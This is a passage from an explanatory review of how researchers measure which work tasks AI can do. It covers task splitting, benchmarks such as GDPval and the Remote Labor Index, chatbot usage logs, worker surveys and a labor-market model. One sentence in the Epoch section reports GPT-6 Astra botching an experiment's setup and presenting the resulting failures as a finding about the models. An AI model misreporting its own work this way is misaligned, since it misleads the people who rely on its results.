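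In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) divided O*NET's tasks into 15,989 activities with one verb and one object, such as "Select method", and arranged them in a hierarchy under more general activities. Gao and Huang identified almost the same number of steps, 15,817, but their steps form a sequence within one activity. "Select method" instead covers every worker who selects a method, including one who is choosing how to stain chromosomes under a microscope.

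| Study | What the researchers split | Size of the pieces | What each piece has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouchel and colleagues | Tasks | 2 to 5 per task | An exposure class |
| Dominski and colleagues | Tasks | 3 to 6 per task | A time share and three ratings |
| Gao and Huang | Detailed activities | 5 to 13 per activity | A place in the sequence and a type |
| Cai and colleagues | Tasks | One verb and one object | A count of AI products |

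In the first three studies, the number of pieces depends largely on the researchers' instructions to the models. A model told to produce at least five steps will divide even "Cut cooked or raw foods" into at least five. Industrial engineers also had to choose how finely to divide manual jobs into elementary motions a century ago, but they could watch the workers.

As with the Civil Service adverts, dividing the work into more groups also tends to increase the measured spread, whatever the work is like. In Gao and Huang's data, the gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from 0.45 with seven groups to about 0.57 with twelve, and was about the same with fifteen.

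If a score is the share of a piece of work that AI could do, the variance of scores is largest when AI can do each piece either completely or not at all. For an average score of m, that maximum is m(1 − m). In the UK Civil Service study, where the average was 0.36, the maximum is about 0.23. The study measured a variance of 0.022 among tasks, about a tenth of that. Any further variation would have to lie inside tasks, and nobody knows how much of it exists.

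The opposite approach is to stay with general activities and note the exceptions. Cai and colleagues assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the more specific ones below it, unless there is evidence that it can't. For example, because AI is good at writing, they would expect it to be good at writing reports and e-mails, but would make an exception for deeply personal love letters.

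Rating activities directly and then correcting the exceptions works well if there are few exceptions, but there may be many. Cai and colleagues classified 13,275 AI software products by the activity they help with. In one group of 222 activities that involve creating some kind of information, 99 had at least one product and 123 had none. However, a missing product is weak evidence that AI can't do something, because people can use a general chatbot to create a budget without buying special software.

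A more practical rule would be to stop dividing work when each piece is something a person could hand to AI and check with less effort than doing it themselves. Noting a customer's address is a separate step for a plumber, but giving that step alone to a chatbot would take longer than writing the address down. If one AI system handles everything from the first message to the booking, then taking the request, noting the address and scheduling the visit can share one score.

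Under this rule, the right unit depends on the available software, so it changes over time. It also depends on the question. For ranking occupations, Dominski and colleagues' comparison suggests that whole tasks are usually detailed enough. But a plumbing firm owner deciding whether to replace the receptionist needs to look at the steps within each task.

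## Tests of AI on real work tasks

Most of the scores described so far come from people or models that read a description of some work and judged how much of it AI could do. Researchers can also give the work to an AI system and ask someone who knows the job whether the result is good enough. One advantage, as Lund and colleagues point out, is that researchers can update such a test as models improve.

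The broadest test so far covers thousands of O*NET tasks. The differences between kinds of work were much smaller than one would expect from the ratings.

### A test of 6,648 text tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on text tasks from nearly every kind of occupation in the US. They worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the working time. It kept 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 63%.
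2. GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of each task, called instances. An instance describes one situation in about 150 words, contains all the information needed, and asks for a text answer.
3. Five of the 41 models answered each instance, in no more than 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative, then rated the five answers. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

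The current results cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks, with 60,845 ratings. Each rating, from 1 to 9, reflects how a manager would see the answer. A rating of 1 to 3 means a person would have to redo most or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means the answer helps but needs editing.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Not usable without edits | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable as it is, and just good enough | 10.3% |
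| 8 | Usable, and as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable, and better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, which gives a success rate of 60%. This rate measures automation potential rather than exposure, because an answer rated 6 may still save a lot of time.

They also calculated the rate for each of O*NET's 22 job families, which are broad groups of occupations. The table shows eight of these families.

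| Job family | Success rate | Average time a person needs, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Educational instruction and library | 61.0% | 7.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 |
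| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |

Success rates for the 22 job families span 19 points, and both the highest and the lowest come from small samples (120 instances for legal work and 184 for installation and repair). The standard deviation of the rates, weighted by each family's number of ratings, is only 4.6 points. Community and social service tasks had a success rate of 61.5%, six points above computer and mathematical tasks.

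### Why longer tasks were only a little harder

Task length also made little difference. Tasks that take a person ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower.

In the fitted curve of Mertens and colleagues, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. A common theory predicts a much steeper fall. It treats a task as a chain of steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a hundred-step task about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

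An earlier study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a slope four times as steep on research and software tasks. With that slope, the success rate would fall from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may explain the difference. METR used problems like finding a subtle bug, where an answer is either right or wrong, whereas a manager might accept many different versions of a letter or a plan.

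Part of the flatness could be an artifact, because the workers estimated how long each task takes, and random errors in those estimates flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to produce their result from METR's slope. Experts also disagree about durations. For the 220 GDPval tasks described below, OpenAI's reviewers put the median at 5.0 hours, while annotations in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) put it at 2.34 hours, but that is only a factor of about two. If all the estimates were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change.

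The design of the instances is a bigger worry. Some families average around 20 hours per task, and a brief that a model can answer in 700 words probably leaves out some of what makes a 20-hour task hard. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit may have hurt the models' performance on long tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter. That seems right about answer quality, but it doesn't account for any hard parts the brief left out.

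The slope also varied by job family. It was steepest for personal care and service, where a tenfold increase in length came with a drop of nearly 10 points. In about half of the families, the slope was not statistically different from zero.

### What a 60% success rate can hide

A success rate is also an average. A 60% rate could mean that AI succeeds 60% of the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others. In the first case, a worker has to check all of the AI's output. In the second, the worker could always give AI the tasks it succeeds on and do the others without it.

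For results that are either a pass or a fail, the total variance depends only on the success rate p, and for the same model and rater it splits into three parts:

p(1 − p) = variance between tasks + variance between instances of the same task + chance

With a pass rate of p = 0.6, the total variance in pass/fail results is p(1 − p) = 0.24. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, differences between job families account for about 0.002 of this, or less than 1%. The rest lies within job families. It combines real differences between tasks and instances, differences between the 41 models, rating error (which also affects exposure scores), and chance, since the same model might pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

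This is strong evidence against large differences between broad kinds of text work. It is much weaker evidence against differences between two tasks in the same job, because the averages by family and length would look the same in either of the cases above. The data could help show which case is true, since 5,335 of the tasks have two instances with five answers each. But the same worker judged all five answers to an instance, so low ratings could come from a hard instance or a strict worker.

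### Why the ratings show more spread

The ratings of whole jobs varied widely among tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.37 in the 2023 human ratings. The test result can also be right, because the test covers a selected part of the work.

GPT-4's filter removed 37% of O*NET tasks, mostly physical ones. Suppose that AI succeeds at none of the removed tasks and at 60% of instances of every remaining task, so that the test would find no differences among them. The variance across all tasks would still be 0.63 × 0.37 × 0.6² ≈ 0.084, a standard deviation of 0.29. The difference in success between text tasks and the rest would alone produce most of the spread the raters found.

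The job families show the same effect. Physical work with tools has some of the lowest scores in Gao and Huang's index, yet the installation, maintenance and repair family has the highest success rate in the test. A mechanic might replace a pump and then write to the customer about it, but the test could include only the writing.

Selection also happens within tasks. GPT-5 checked that each instance represented a meaningful portion of its task and that a model could complete it with text alone. If a task is partly physical or involves talking to people, the test therefore measures only the part a language model can do. This removes most of the differences between the steps of one task, which Gao and Huang and others tried to measure, before anyone rates an answer.

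Even for office work, the instances leave out parts of the job, such as finding the right file, working in the company's software or asking a colleague a question. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results describe what AI can do with the information it is given, not what firms will find practical.

The Civil Service ratings fit this explanation fairly well. The adverts describe mostly office work, and the ratings of tasks in the same role had a standard deviation of only 0.12. Text tasks seem to resemble one another more than tasks in general do, and most of the spread seems to be in jobs that combine text with physical work or personal contact.

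The tested models are also old by now. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, and the gain was about the same for short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimate that success rates would reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continued, which they consider an upper bound because progress may slow. At an average success rate of 95%, the variance across tasks could be at most p(1 − p), or about 0.05, so success rates could vary little among these tasks and the average would describe nearly all of them well.

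### Complete work products

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI on larger pieces of work from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. It includes only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing.

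For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the professional's work with AI models' work without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The results varied more than those of Mertens and colleagues. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. In some occupations every model did badly, while in others several models nearly matched the professionals. GPT-5 did best on plain text files, and Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

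The occupation figures are not very reliable because only five of the 220 tasks come from each occupation. Each model tried each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 45 verdicts per occupation. If AI had a 50% chance of winning on every task, the standard error of the occupation's win rate would be about 7 points. If it always won on half the occupation's tasks and always lost on the rest, the standard error would be about 22 points, because the 45 verdicts would amount to only five independent results. A five-task average is therefore less reliable for occupations where AI's success varies more between tasks. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which adds noise.

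GDPval also covers a narrower range of tasks than its list of occupations suggests. Its 220 tasks correspond to 208 of the nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks, and they exclude physical work, proprietary software and anything that requires communication between people. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations. These tasks are longer, with a median of 4.0 hours, and have a median of six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. Together, the two sets cover only 80 occupations.

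### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used still larger pieces of work. It collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

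An AI agent gets the original brief and input files from a freelance project. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the work they paid for. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still not look professional.

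When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The later figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (mid-2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The number of projects and the variance are calculated from the rate.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Variance of the results, p(1 − p) |
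|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 0.24 |

The values in the last column have grown about tenfold in a year. In October 2025, AI failed at almost every project, so the average was a good predictor for nearly any one of them. Now the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25, so a freelancer who knows only the average can predict very little about a particular job. As AI improves, an average can therefore become less informative for a while, then more informative again as it nears 100%.

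The early failures were uneven. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the index's creators, says agents could often complete parts of a project but could not reliably complete all of it. Evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's work to the freelancer's on images such as logos, which Sehwag thinks is partly because taste matters so much in that work. The AI did not have this advantage on complex projects with detailed specifications.

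### How much depends on the choice of tasks

In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems succeeded at about 70% of short text tasks, 48% of professional work products and 2.5% of freelance projects. The standards differed, since a text answer only had to be good enough, while a GDPval product had to match an experienced professional's. But success rates varied much more between the tests than between job families in the test by Mertens and colleagues. A task's size and completeness seem to affect success more than its field.

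Newer benchmarks differ as widely, even where their fields overlap. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best agent scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take a person several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reports a best score of 12% on tasks from eleven specialist fields, including law and finance.

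The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Kan, Megalaa and Patel wanted a hard test for the strongest models and included fields like chip design and quantitative trading. Still, a researcher's estimate of how well AI does legal work could be very different depending on who picked the tasks. The ranking of the models also depends on the field. In a later update, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

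Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents and concluded that the tasks in all three are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole digital job. The benchmarks probably track AI's usefulness well. But they leave out work that AI may do worse, like working out what the client wants, so they probably understate how much AI's performance varies between tasks within a job.

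### Differences between instances of the same task

The idea of a "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The term means that AI can do one task well and another badly even when the two look equally hard to a person. The same could be true of two instances of one task, in which case even perfect task scores would hide differences within a task.

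The most direct evidence comes from Patwardhan and colleagues, who rewrote the GDPval requests to be 42% as long on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files or how to format the product. The tasks were otherwise the same, but GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Two employees with the same O*NET task may therefore get quite different help from AI if one has a manager who writes careful briefs and the other has a manager who writes a single line.

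In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so they dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it. When they asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's house style and gave it many examples, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. Both tasks could easily fall under one entry in a task list, such as "prepare charts and graphics".

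In a test described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, with about the same background information as a new employee. The two best models met 65% of the items on the scoring rubrics. Hong and colleagues point out that this does not mean AI could do 65% of the work, because the items it met may have been the easier ones and a supervisor would have rejected or revised every product. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment too little room to answer, which caused 22% of the runs to return nothing, and then presented this as a finding about the models.

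In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six met the standard for an employee in a November rerun with newer models. These results cover few tasks and a single employer, so they are more useful as examples than as estimates.

To measure how much instances of a task differ, researchers need several instances and several attempts at each, because otherwise they can't separate a hard instance from bad luck. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on ten programming problems from companies' private code, with 640 scored attempts, or eight per problem for each combination. The best combination, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). It could have done so by solving about four problems every time or by solving each of the ten in some attempts, which would mean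 very different things for a software team.

The 220 tasks in GDPval take a professional 404 minutes each on average, and reviewing an AI's work on one takes 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the task without AI if the result isn't good enough. With a success rate of 39%, this takes about 360 minutes on average, a saving of 44 minutes. If the professional could tell in advance which 39% would succeed, and used AI only for those, the average would fall to about 291 minutes. That would save 113 minutes, more than twice as much, with the same model and the same average success rate.

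## Records of AI use and reports from workers

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and economists have begun to ask workers which parts of their jobs they use AI for. Both sources measure adoption, but they differ on where people use AI most.

Much of the disagreement comes from labelling. A chatbot conversation has no job title or O*NET code attached, so researchers have to infer what work it belongs to.

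### From Copilot conversations to activity scores

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed about 200,000 conversations that people in the US had with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2024. They labelled each conversation once for the user goal, which is what the person is trying to get done, and once for the AI action, which is what the system does to help. If someone wants help printing a document, the user goal falls under operating office equipment and the AI action under training people to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels had no activity in common.

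GPT-4o could label each conversation with as many of O*NET's 332 intermediate activities as applied, and each label then got an equal part of the conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues decided against labelling by task because they didn't know the users' occupations. Programming is a single intermediate activity, but data scientists, web developers and about 30 other occupations each have their own programming tasks, and a request for code looks much the same whoever sends it.

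They calculated an occupation's score from its activities:

occupation score = Σ w_j u_j c_j s_j

Here w_j is the weight of activity j in the occupation, based on O*NET's ratings of relevance and importance. The indicator u_j is 1 if the activity accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate c_j is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, as judged by a smaller model. The scope s_j is the share of conversations in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, then averaged the two.

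Suppose an occupation has two activities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, and the second falls below the 0.05% cut-off, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Because this score is given to a whole activity, it can't show whether Copilot helps one occupation with the activity more than another. The conversations used to calculate it can also be very different from the work. A conversation in which someone asks what a mitochondrion is may get the label "Research biological or ecological phenomena", the same as a working biologist's. The scope rating lowers the score for shallow questions like this, but it lowers the biologist's score too.

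Tomlinson and colleagues also chose the 0.05% cut-off for convenience, to minimize the number of occupations with either none or all of their activities covered. They found that the share of workers whose jobs look mostly covered changes greatly with the cut-off, so they recommend using the scores only to compare occupations. In these comparisons, the scores agree fairly well with the 2023 ratings, with a correlation of 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across broad occupation groups.

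### Claude use, task by task

Anthropic matches Claude conversations to individual O*NET tasks. Its first study used a program called Clio to assign each of about a million conversations to one task. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used such records to build a measure they call observed exposure. It covers work-related conversations on the Claude website and requests that companies' software sends to Claude.

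A task scores above zero only if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of it, about 0.0025% of the traffic, and the 2023 ratings list it as feasible for an LLM, alone or with added software. The 100-use minimum protects privacy and removes unreliable counts. Such a task scores between 0.5, if people always work on it with Claude, and 1, if Claude always does it without them. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

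Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to these scores were above zero, or one or two in an occupation with twenty tasks. About 30% of workers are in occupations, such as cook and lifeguard, where every task scores zero.

The 100-use minimum can give different scores to tasks with nearly equal use. A task with 99 uses scores 0, while one with 100 scores at least 0.5. Tasks in large occupations also reach the minimum more easily. If 5% of the workers in each of two occupations have one recorded conversation about a similar task, an occupation with 100,000 workers produces 5,000 conversations and one with 1,000 workers produces 50. The smaller occupation's task scores 0 even though its workers use Claude equally often.

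Under the feasibility condition, a lack of recorded use can lower a task's score to zero if the 2023 ratings overstate what AI can do, but no amount of use can raise the score if they understate it. The measure therefore leaves out about 3% of Claude use, which was on tasks that the 2023 ratings had classed as unexposed.

Observed exposure is 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, where LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks. Anthropic concludes that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, but some of this gap comes from the scoring. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always worked on it together with Claude, each of those tasks would score 0.5 and the total would be 47%. The 33% therefore understates the share of these tasks that people use Claude for.

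### What workers report

Chat logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed both users and non-users, with about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. In the last round, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

Each worker typed in a job title, which the survey software matched to an official occupation. The worker then saw the ten detailed work activities that O*NET ranks as most important for that occupation and selected the ones that were part of their job, 4.7 on average. AI users also selected the activities they regularly used AI for. Bick and colleagues call these activities "tasks".

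Bick and colleagues calculated an adoption rate for each work activity, which is the share of workers doing that activity who use AI for it. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Several activities had a rate of zero, including driving trucks and preparing patient treatment areas. Bick and colleagues also calculated the share of workers in each occupation who use AI for any part of their job.

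| Share of workers using AI | Occupations | Detailed activities |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 19% | 57% |
| 20% to 50% | 41% | 40% |
| 50% to 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Over 70% | 16% | 0% |

In 97% of activities, fewer than half of the workers who do the activity use AI for it. Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow".

Occupations have higher AI adoption rates than single activities because a worker who uses AI for any one activity counts as a user. If workers did five activities and had an independent 30% chance of using AI for each one, about 83% would use it for at least one. An occupation's adoption rate can therefore be high even when most workers use AI for only a small part of the job.

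The activity only weakly predicts whether a given worker uses AI for it. Differences between activities explain about 11% of the variation in use, and differences between occupations explain about the same. Accounting for the individual worker as well raises the figure to 44%, since some people use AI for most of what they do and others for almost nothing. Age, sex, race and education explain little of this difference between workers. Low figures are partly unavoidable for a yes-or-no outcome that is uncommon everywhere. But the large effect of the individual worker means that much of the variation isn't chance, and even an accurate score for an activity could not capture it.

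The 2023 exposure scores predict the survey's adoption rates moderately well. The version that gives full credit to tasks needing added software explains 44% of the variation in adoption between intermediate activities and 50% between occupations. The largest gaps between predicted and reported use were often in clerical jobs. Based on their exposure, 54% of receptionists would be expected to use AI, but only 8% said they did. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills could explain such gaps.

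Some of the other gaps between predicted and reported AI use are hard to believe. The survey found that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI at work, three times the predicted share. Bick and colleagues included any occupation with at least 20 responses, and an estimate of 61% from 20 responses would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The respondents are also paid members of an online panel, who may use AI more than other people in manual jobs, even though the survey matches official statistics on occupation, earnings and industry. But people may not notice AI built into their usual software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

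### How a generic label hides differences

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot by calculating what share of all AI use falls under each of the 332 intermediate activities. The survey's shares correlated at only 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Correlations between the companies' own records were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

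A few activities account for most of the disagreement. For each source, the table shows the activity with the largest share, under a shortened name, and the percentage of US workers whose occupation includes that activity in O*NET.

| Intermediate activity | Workers whose occupation includes it | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2.4% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
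| Designing computer systems or applications | 11.5% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents. For most occupations, O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. A program that classifies conversations from their text alone can detect editing but usually can't determine what the document is for, so it assigns the generic label. Similarly, if an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, the correct O*NET activity is "Research topics in area of expertise", but the program may assign "Analyze data to identify trends or relationships among variables", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

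A generic label hides the differences a study of tasks is meant to find. Suppose half of the conversations labelled "editing" are about polishing e-mails, which the AI completes 90% of the time, and half are about revising contracts, which it completes 40% of the time. The activity's completion rate is 65%, and the records don't show that the two kinds of editing differ. When researchers turn activity scores into occupation scores, the 65% counts toward the few occupations for which O*NET lists editing. The contract conversations don't count toward the score for lawyers, who may have sent many of them.

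Unlike the chat labels, which don't show the purpose of the work, the survey labels don't show the step that AI helped with. Respondents can choose only from a list of ten activities, so a manager who uses AI to edit memos might choose "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", and so might a manager who uses it to plan a budget. Neither source is precise enough to show which steps of a particular job people use AI for.

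Differences in what the sources count also matter. OpenAI counts every message, while Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations. Bick and colleagues point out that the number of conversations about an activity depends on how many people do it, how many of them use AI for it, and how many conversations each use takes. A programmer may need many conversations to fix one bug, while a teacher may need one to write a quiz.

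Broader categories remove some of the disagreement. With 37 general activities instead of 332 intermediate ones, the survey's correlation with ChatGPT's records rises from 0.11 to 0.54, and its correlation with Claude's rises from 0.34 to 0.54. Copilot's correlation with the survey stays around 0.2, even with nine categories. But a category broad enough for the sources to agree may combine work that AI does well with work it can't do at all.

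### Whose conversations the records contain

People who use a particular AI product aren't representative of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of business use, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

A score built on these records therefore mixes how useful AI is for a job with how many people in the job use that product. To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score, keeping the 2023 ratings the same and changing only the conversation data, which came from different releases of Claude data and from Copilot. In an otherwise identical analysis of employment, switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimated effect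 in every release that had both.

Yin and Ogut also adjusted the scores to weight each occupation by its share of employment. This reduced the estimated effect by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for Claude, whose users differ more from the workforce. In a hypothetical retraining program, 39% of the money would go to different occupations depending on whether officials used the platform's weights or the workforce's.

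The adjustment may overcorrect. Programmers are overrepresented among Claude users partly because Claude is useful for programming, and dividing by their overrepresentation removes some of this real difference along with the bias. Yin and Ogut treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the bounds of a plausible range, which seems sensible. This range assumes that the selection of tasks within occupations pushes the estimates in the same direction as the selection of occupations. That assumption cannot yet be checked because nobody has representative data linking workers' time to the O*NET tasks in these records.

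### Work that is missing from the task list

The chat-log analyses and the survey both sort AI use into O*NET's categories, so neither can correctly place work that O*NET doesn't list. Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) interviewed workers for *TaskNet* to find out how much is missing. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the main results.

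The researchers conducted 132 interviews in six occupations, which produced 2,726 task descriptions. They combined these into 202 task statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing one.

Wang and colleagues tested the new lists on descriptions from workers whose interviews they had not used to write the statements. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers reported, and O*NET covered 79%. New statements make up 39% of TaskNet's list, but O*NET missed only 21% of the reported tasks, so the tasks it lacks are probably ones that fewer workers mention.

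The test probably favors TaskNet because its lists and the test descriptions come from the same kind of interview. In the reverse comparison, TaskNet matched only 75% of O*NET's tasks and 72.5% of the activities in job postings, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). Each list seems to miss things that the other includes.

The new lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others. Suppose an occupation's O*NET tasks have an average score of 0.5 but leave out 21% of the work. The true average would be 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395 if AI could do none of the missing work and 0.605 if it could do all of it. The missing tasks could therefore change the score by about 0.1 in either direction, which is enough to move many occupations across a cut-off. Because some scores are too high and others too low, researchers can't correct them by adding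 a fixed amount to every score.

This evidence covers only six occupations. In jobs where the work is changing faster, the gaps could be larger.

### Why a task without recorded use may still be feasible

Records of use are more informative about tasks that appear in them than about tasks that don't. If people have used Claude for a task at work at least 100 times, some of them evidently find it worth trying. The records can also show which tasks in an occupation people use AI for first, and how this changes between releases. They don't show that AI does the task well, because Anthropic's measure doesn't test whether the work succeeded, and Copilot's completion rate is a model's judgment based on the conversation.

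A zero is much harder to interpret because, as Mouchel and colleagues note, people may do the task with another company's model or with specialized software, as many lawyers do. So they didn't treat every zero as equally reliable when they adjusted their index to Claude use.

Chat logs don't capture all uses of AI. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, added up Claude conversations by general activity and found none about operating vehicles, which the Pew Research Center had expected AI to affect strongly. They concluded that this activity was at least not exposed to chatbots. That is reasonable, but Claude's data wouldn't include other kinds of AI, such as the systems that drive taxis.

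People may also not have learned to use AI yet. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI users who had been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users in the same occupation. This could be because enthusiasts start early. To reduce this problem, Bick and colleagues estimated how likely workers were to use AI for their other activities from how often other people use it for those activities. Workers whose estimated likelihood of using AI for the rest of their job was 10 percentage points higher were 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given activity. The estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful when they compare only people in the same detailed occupation. Still, if using AI for one activity does lead workers to use it for others, many tasks are done without AI today because the worker hasn't started using it.

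A task that AI has taken over completely may also drop out of the data. If a company replaces its telephone agents with an AI system from a small supplier, the agents no longer have that job by the next survey, and the change does not appear in Claude conversations. Low reported AI use in a survey of workers could therefore mean that AI does either very little of the work or nearly all of it.

In the survey, none of the workers who record service or repair activities said they used AI to record them, but the true share may not be zero. An activity needed only 20 responses to be included, and if the true share were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time. Even a true share close to zero would be weak evidence about what AI can do, since models did well on the written parts of repair work in the tests by Mertens and colleagues.

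## What the spread of tasks means for jobs and pay

Two jobs with the same average exposure can fare differently once firms start using AI, depending on how that exposure is spread across tasks. If a chatbot becomes slightly better at everything a customer service agent does, the firm may need fewer agents. If software takes over a salesperson's expense reports and nothing else, the salesperson can spend the extra time selling.

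### A model with an average and a spread

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, turned this idea into a model and tested it on employment data. In the model, a job consists of tasks that workers or software can do. AI makes the software for some tasks cheaper, and workers then choose how to divide their hours. For small improvements in AI, the change in employment in one job at one firm is approximately

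change in employment ≈ −a × m + b × C + effect of the firm's growth

where

m = Σ w_k e_k and C = Σ w_k (e_k − m)²

Here e_k is how much AI improves the software for task k, and w_k is the weight given to the task for its importance. The weights add up to 1. The average exposure is m, and C is the variance of exposure across the job's tasks, which Hampole and colleagues call concentration.

AI lowers demand for the job by replacing labor in the exposed tasks, but it also raises demand by making the job's output cheaper, so the firm wants more of that output. The number a is positive if firms can replace labor with software within a task more easily than they can replace one occupation's work with another's.

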